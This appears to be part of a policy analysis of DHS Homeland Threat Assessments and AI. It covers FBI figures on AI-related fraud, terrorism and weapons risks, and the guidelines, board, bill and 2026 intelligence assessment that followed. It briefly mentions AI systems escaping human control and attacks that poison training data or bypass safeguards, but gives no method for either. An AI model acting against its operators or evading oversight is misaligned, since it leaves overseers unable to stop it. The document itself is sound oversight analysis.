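
### Fraud

In the 2020 edition, DHS put reported losses from all cybercrime in 2018 at more than $2.7 billion. By 2022, according to the 2024 edition, that much was lost to e-mail fraud alone, in which criminals take over business e-mail accounts and use them to make unauthorized transfers. The section on financially motivated hacking describes these losses without mentioning AI. Six pages earlier, however, DHS wrote that AI improved social engineering by spies, and convincing false messages are just as useful for fraud.

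The 2025 edition partly fills this gap. In the passages MeriTalk quotes or summarizes, DHS comes closest to discussing fraud when it says AI makes phishing e-mails quicker and cheaper to produce. Many frauds begin with phishing, but those passages contain no loss estimates and don't mention cloned voices or fake celebrity endorsements.

The FBI published better figures in April 2026. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* counts complaints that Americans made to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. Of about a million complaints in 2025, 22,364 contained AI-related information. PPC Land notes that this was the first annual report to separate out AI losses, so there is no earlier total to compare them with.

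| Type of crime, 2025 | AI-related losses | All reported losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business e-mail fraud | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
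| All complaints | $893 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

Investment scammers use AI to hold thousands of slightly different conversations at once and to make videos in which celebrities or executives appear to recommend a fake opportunity. In business e-mail fraud, scammers use chatbots to imitate an executive's writing and cloned voices to request a payment. "Distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, cost victims just over $5 million. Impostors also use AI to disguise their voices in online job interviews, and the FBI says their usual goal seems to be access to a company's network.

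The true share of fraud involving AI is probably higher than 4.3 percent, because the count relies on victims' reports and the FBI says many victims do not realize that AI may have played a part. Victims cannot tell whether AI wrote a well-written e-mail, which may be why the share for business e-mail fraud is so low. The count may also include some cases it shouldn't, since "AI-related information" is a broad phrase that could cover a scam that merely promised profits from AI-run trading. Investment fraud made up 71 percent of the AI-related losses, so even a modest number of such cases would matter.

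The figures also don't show how much money criminals would have stolen without AI. Investment complaints that mentioned AI involved an average loss of about $145,000, compared with $117,000 for the others. AI may have made the scams more convincing, or people who lose more may look harder at how it happened. Total reported losses more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, mostly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They doubled again over the next three years, while losses from business e-mail fraud, the crime DHS singled out in the 2024 edition, rose only about 12 percent. Online fraud was already growing fast without generative AI, and the totals show no obvious jump when it arrived.

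### Terrorism

The terrorism section of the 2024 edition does not mention AI. DHS observed that some racially motivated extremists had improved the quality of their online videos and magazines, but did not say why. A year later, it expected foreign terrorist groups and domestic violent extremists to use generative AI "to support their operations, messaging, and recruitment", MeriTalk reported.

The part about messaging has the most support. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), a report on a bill to require yearly assessments of terrorists' use of generative AI, says ISIS, al-Qaeda, Hezbollah and Hamas use AI to automate and spread propaganda "on a massive scale". The committee gives no examples or figures, and its confidence is hard to reconcile with the bill itself, which calls the challenges "not well understood".

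More propaganda does not automatically bring extremists more recruits. AI may let them publish more without making their material more persuasive, as happened at the Russian site DC Weekly. An isolated sympathizer might respond differently to a chatbot that talks with him for weeks, but neither DHS's quoted statement nor the committee's report addresses this.

The word "operations" could mean anything from translating a leaflet to planning an attack, so the claim is as hard to test as the one in the 2024 edition that used "bolster". The committee offers no evidence that AI has helped extremists carry out attacks they could not have managed without it.

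### Chemical and biological weapons

The 2024 edition covers weapons of mass destruction in a single box. DHS wrote that the growing use of AI in scientific research, especially biotechnology, "raises the potential" for someone to create new chemical compounds that endanger public health, deliberately or by accident. It gave no probability for this and cited no cases. DHS also wrote there that deliberate chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on the United States would "likely be limited".

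Those two judgments are compatible because designing a harmful compound is only one part of an attack. An attacker must also obtain materials, make the substance and use it without being caught, and software helps less with physical work than with information. There are fewer practical obstacles to an accident, because a legitimate laboratory where an AI system proposed a dangerous compound would already have the equipment and materials.

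DHS went further in a separate 2024 report required by President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Its office for countering weapons of mass destruction concluded that AI could lower the barriers to planning and carrying out attacks with these weapons for people of widely varying skill. It also found that gaps in the rules on biological and chemical research, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous results more likely, whether intended or not.

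This adds to the HTA's box an account of who might benefit and a weakness that the government could fix. It is still an argument about what might happen. As DHS had predicted, no large attack of this kind on the United States is known to have occurred in 2024, but such attacks were already so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence about the effect of AI.

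## How far the report shaped US policy on AI

The HTA has had little traceable effect on US policy on AI. The clearest sign of any effect is that DHS cited it when announcing an advisory board, but President Biden had already ordered the department to create that board. The department's main guidance on AI risk came out of a separate process and covers dangers that the HTA mostly leaves out, such as AI systems that fail without anyone attacking them.

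### AI as a tool of known enemies

In the executive summary of the 2024 assessment, DHS wrote that accessible AI tools "likely will bolster our adversaries' tactics". The sentence comes just after heat waves, droughts and floods in a paragraph on things that could "compound" other threats. A year later, MeriTalk reported that DHS expected generative AI to complicate existing threats to the country. In both editions, the danger comes from hostile governments, hackers and extremists the department was already watching, and AI makes them more effective.

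An intelligence office would naturally focus on people who might misuse AI, because its analysts study what people intend and are able to do, and a faulty program in a power company's control room has no intentions. But the HTA has never been only about enemies. The 2020 edition had a chapter on natural disasters, and the 2024 edition ended with a page on climate change that warned of more accidents in Arctic waters. The HTA said little about harm that AI could cause without anyone intending it.

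The 2024 edition comes closest with its remark that AI-assisted research might accidentally create dangerous chemical compounds. It also has a bullet point on "Smart City" technologies, such as the sensors and cloud computing that cities use to run their services. In that bullet point, DHS warned that adopting new technology can create risks, but it did not mention AI, and the risk it described was still that an attacker would break in.

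### The April 2024 guidelines

Seven months after the 2024 edition, DHS issued safety and security guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA led the work, which started from risk assessments that the federal agencies responsible for the 16 infrastructure sectors had finished in January 2024, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*.

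CISA sorted the risks into attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks* gives the definitions. At a hypothetical water utility, a hacker would be using AI to attack if he had a chatbot write the e-mail that steals an engineer's password. An intruder would be targeting an AI system if he corrupted the data from which the utility's software learns to spot contamination. If the software missed contamination because nobody had trained it on winter readings, that would be a design failure, with no attacker involved.

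The HTA's editions cover these categories unevenly.

| Document | Hostile use of AI | Attacks on AI systems | Failures of design or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 edition, influence and cyber chapters | Automated memes | None | None |
| 2024 edition | Propaganda, malware, social engineering | None | One clause on accidental chemical compounds |
| 2025 edition, as MeriTalk reports it | Propaganda, hacking, extremism | Altered training data, bypassed safeguards | Wrong outputs, but only after tampering |
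| April 2024 guidelines | Attacks on infrastructure | Yes | Yes |

The HTA is broader than the guidelines in that it covers foreign propaganda campaigns that use AI. CISA defined attacks using AI as attacks on infrastructure, so its categories exclude these campaigns.

The two documents agree on hostile use. The sector agencies consistently told CISA that AI could help adversaries expand and improve their existing cyber methods, which is almost exactly the HTA's position. But the agencies also reported on how their own sectors were using AI, listing more than 150 beneficial uses. Sectors that depend on AI need to know whether it works, so the safeguards the agencies described include checking data and models before relying on them and having people oversee automated processes.

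Neither the 2024 edition nor the passages MeriTalk quotes from the 2025 edition mention loss of human control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. The guidelines' failure category is broad enough to include some cases of this, and human oversight is a partial safeguard, but CISA was mainly concerned with malfunctions.

The omission was easier to defend in 2023 than a year later. Most infrastructure operators were using AI for jobs they had already partly automated, and the sector agencies saw more complex uses as still in the future. By October 2024, DHS was warning about building AI into critical systems, but only because attackers might tamper with the training data. DHS had noted in its own guidelines six months earlier that a model trained on clean data can also be wrong.

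### What would count as influence

A policy may resemble the Homeland Threat Assessment without having been influenced by it. The best evidence of influence is officials citing the assessment in support of the policy, though officials often decide first and look for supporting quotations afterwards. Shared wording is weaker evidence, because two documents from the same department may both have borrowed from a third. If a policy only came after the assessment, the timing shows that influence was possible, not that it occurred.

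The HTA may also have influenced decisions without being cited. For example, a state official might have read the 2024 edition and bought training on deepfakes. No such case has surfaced, but one would be hard for outsiders to find.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on October 30, 2023, less than seven weeks after the date on the 2024 edition of the HTA. Only the timing connects the two, and it is weak evidence that the HTA influenced the order. The order gave new tasks to agencies across the government, and the White House had probably been drafting it well before the HTA came out.

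The order explains the policies that followed. It required the sector risk assessments behind the April guidelines (Paganini, 2024, *CISA guidelines to protect critical infrastructure against AI-based threats*) and the creation of the department's AI board (Biometric Update, *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure*). President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

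DHS announced its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024. The announcement, which appears in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board*, names the 2024 Homeland Threat Assessment and quotes it twice, on AI-assisted attacks against infrastructure and on China's development of AI that could undermine US cyber defenses.

The announcement's first quotation slightly distorts the HTA. In the HTA, DHS wrote that hackers had "begun testing" AI-developed malware against targets including pipelines and railways, and added in an aside that such technology had the potential to make attacks larger and faster. The announcement, as SecurityInfoWatch reproduces it, starts quoting partway through the aside. The quotation therefore presents pipelines and railways as targets of attacks that AI might make possible one day, and omits the sentence's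 only claim about something that had already happened, which was that testing had begun.

The slip is small, but it suggests that DHS cited the HTA to support a decision already made. Biden had ordered the board's creation six months earlier. DHS was also quoting its own report, which is weaker evidence of influence than a citation by Congress or the White House would have been. At most, the HTA helped DHS explain to the public why the board was needed.

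The board's main product was DHS's *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, published in November 2024. The board was purely advisory. Its unpaid members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft, the governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle and civil rights leaders.

Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) summarizes the framework's voluntary recommendations for the organizations that build, run and oversee AI. Cloud companies should watch for unusual activity and provide clear ways to report it. Developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities, biases and ways of failing, and support independent assessments of the riskier ones. Infrastructure operators should monitor how AI performs in use and share the results with developers. The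 framework also asks universities and consumer advocates to help develop standards and tests, and governments to support safety research and set rules.

Little of this could have come from the HTA, which has almost nothing on how to build or run AI safely. The framework uses the three risk categories from the April guidelines. In the opening letter, Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas credits the White House, the AI Safety Institute and CISA, but does not mention I&A. The first risk he names is a false alert, which can happen without an attacker.

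One sentence in the letter does resemble the HTA. Mayorkas wrote that adversaries "are using and will continue to use AI" for cyberattacks on infrastructure, and six weeks earlier the 2025 edition had predicted that hackers "will continue to use advancements in generative AI". The similarity is little evidence that the HTA influenced the letter, because many officials used similar wording in 2024.

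US policy may even have influenced the report. The 2024 edition does not cover attacks on AI systems. The April guidelines made such attacks one of three main categories, and the 2025 edition, published that October, includes them. CISA belongs to the network of offices that contributes to the HTA, so it could easily have passed the idea on. This argument also rests only on timing, but it is at least as strong as any argument from timing that the HTA influenced policy.

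### Congress and H.R. 1736

The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, H.R. 1736, would require DHS to assess the terrorism threat from generative AI, a subject the 2025 Homeland Threat Assessment covered only briefly. DHS would consult the Director of National Intelligence and deliver the first assessment within a year of the bill becoming law, then one a year for five more years.

Each assessment would have to analyze incidents from the previous calendar year in which a "foreign terrorist organization or individual" used or tried to use generative AI to spread violent extremist messages and help radicalize and recruit people, or to get better at developing or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DHS would also have to recommend countermeasures, protect privacy and civil liberties, and brief Congress within 30 days. It would exchange information with fusion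 centers, the state and local offices where police and federal agencies pool intelligence. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at less than $500,000 through 2030.

Some of these requirements would correct weaknesses in the HTA. The HTA makes forecasts, with examples at the department's discretion, whereas the bill would require an account of actual incidents, which readers could check. The department would have to post the unclassified part online, and that part could not contain anything marked "For Official Use Only", the label on the unpublished 2026 draft.

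The bill also covers propaganda and weapons of mass destruction but not most of what terrorists do, including shootings, car attacks and homemade bombs. If someone used a chatbot to choose a target and plan a shooting, DHS would not have to include the case. Such cases fall under the 2025 edition's warning about AI supporting extremists' "operations", the part of the warning for which public evidence is weakest and a yearly count would help most. The bill also does not list domestic extremist groups among those whose incidents DHS must analyze. The word "individual" may cover Americans acting alone, though one could also read "foreign" as applying to "individual".

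The bill has met little opposition in Congress. The House Committee on Homeland Security approved it by 21 votes to 0 on September 3, 2025. The full House passed it by voice vote on November 19, under a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and is normally used for uncontroversial bills. It went to the Senate's homeland security committee the next day. Senators Rick Scott and Cynthia Lummis introduced a Senate version, S. 4762, on June 11, 2026, and it went to the same committee. No Senate vote on either bill is known, and both will lapse if they are not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

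The committee's report on the bill never cites the HTA. It names one hearing that informed the bill, held in March 2025 on how terrorists use the internet to recruit. The four witnesses came from three think tanks and a university. None represented DHS, though they may have read the HTA. The bill's language on messaging and recruitment overlaps with the 2025 edition's, but those terms are commonly used to describe what extremist groups do online.

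The bill calls the challenges of terrorists' use of AI "not well understood", and the committee approved that wording six months after the hearing and nearly a year after DHS had publicly addressed the subject. Members would have had little reason to order another assessment if they thought the HTA had settled the question. The bill allows DHS to draw on its "existing products", which would include the HTA, so the new assessment could still use material from the 2025 edition.

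### The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

The HTA was not published in the spring of 2026, but the intelligence community's ATA came out in March as usual. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) describes the ATA as a response to a law that requires it. This modestly supports H.R. 1736, which would create a legal duty to report on AI and terrorism, though such a duty does not guarantee publication.

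The ATA gives AI its own section, next to quantum computing. It is mostly about which country will lead in AI, whereas the HTA was about who would use AI against Americans. The ATA calls China the most capable competitor and says it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. It also stresses the importance of designing and making advanced chips at home, and notes that militaries have used AI in recent wars to influence targeting and speed up decisions.

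The ATA says little about the use of AI by hackers and terrorists, the HTA's main concerns. Its AI section says the technology could influence cyber operations, but its cyber section does not mention AI, even though Anthropic had described a largely automated Chinese spying campaign four months earlier. The ATA reports that ransomware groups are moving to faster, high-volume attacks but does not say whether AI is the reason. The terrorism section says Islamist extremists reach younger audiences "through their use of technology", without naming AI.

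Election interference has also lost prominence. DHS's 2024 edition devoted a full page to threats to the coming presidential election. The ATA, published less than eight months before the midterms, has no heading for foreign influence in its table of contents, and its sections on the homeland, AI and cyber threats do not discuss interference in US elections. This fits the wider federal retreat from the subject after January 2025.

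The ATA goes further than the HTA on human control, though. It says it is essential to "make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys them widely. This danger comes from the government's own technology, without a foreign enemy. The passage is short and general, and nobody could later check it as a forecast because it gives no probability, describes no incident and does not explain what losing control would involve. Still, it acknowledges a kind of risk that has no obvious place in the HTA's view of AI.

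In October 2026 President Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", and the Washington Examiner reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, would lead it. Clayton's office publishes the Annual Threat Assessment (ATA). That puts the intelligence community's view of AI closer to the center of policy than the Department of Homeland Security's.
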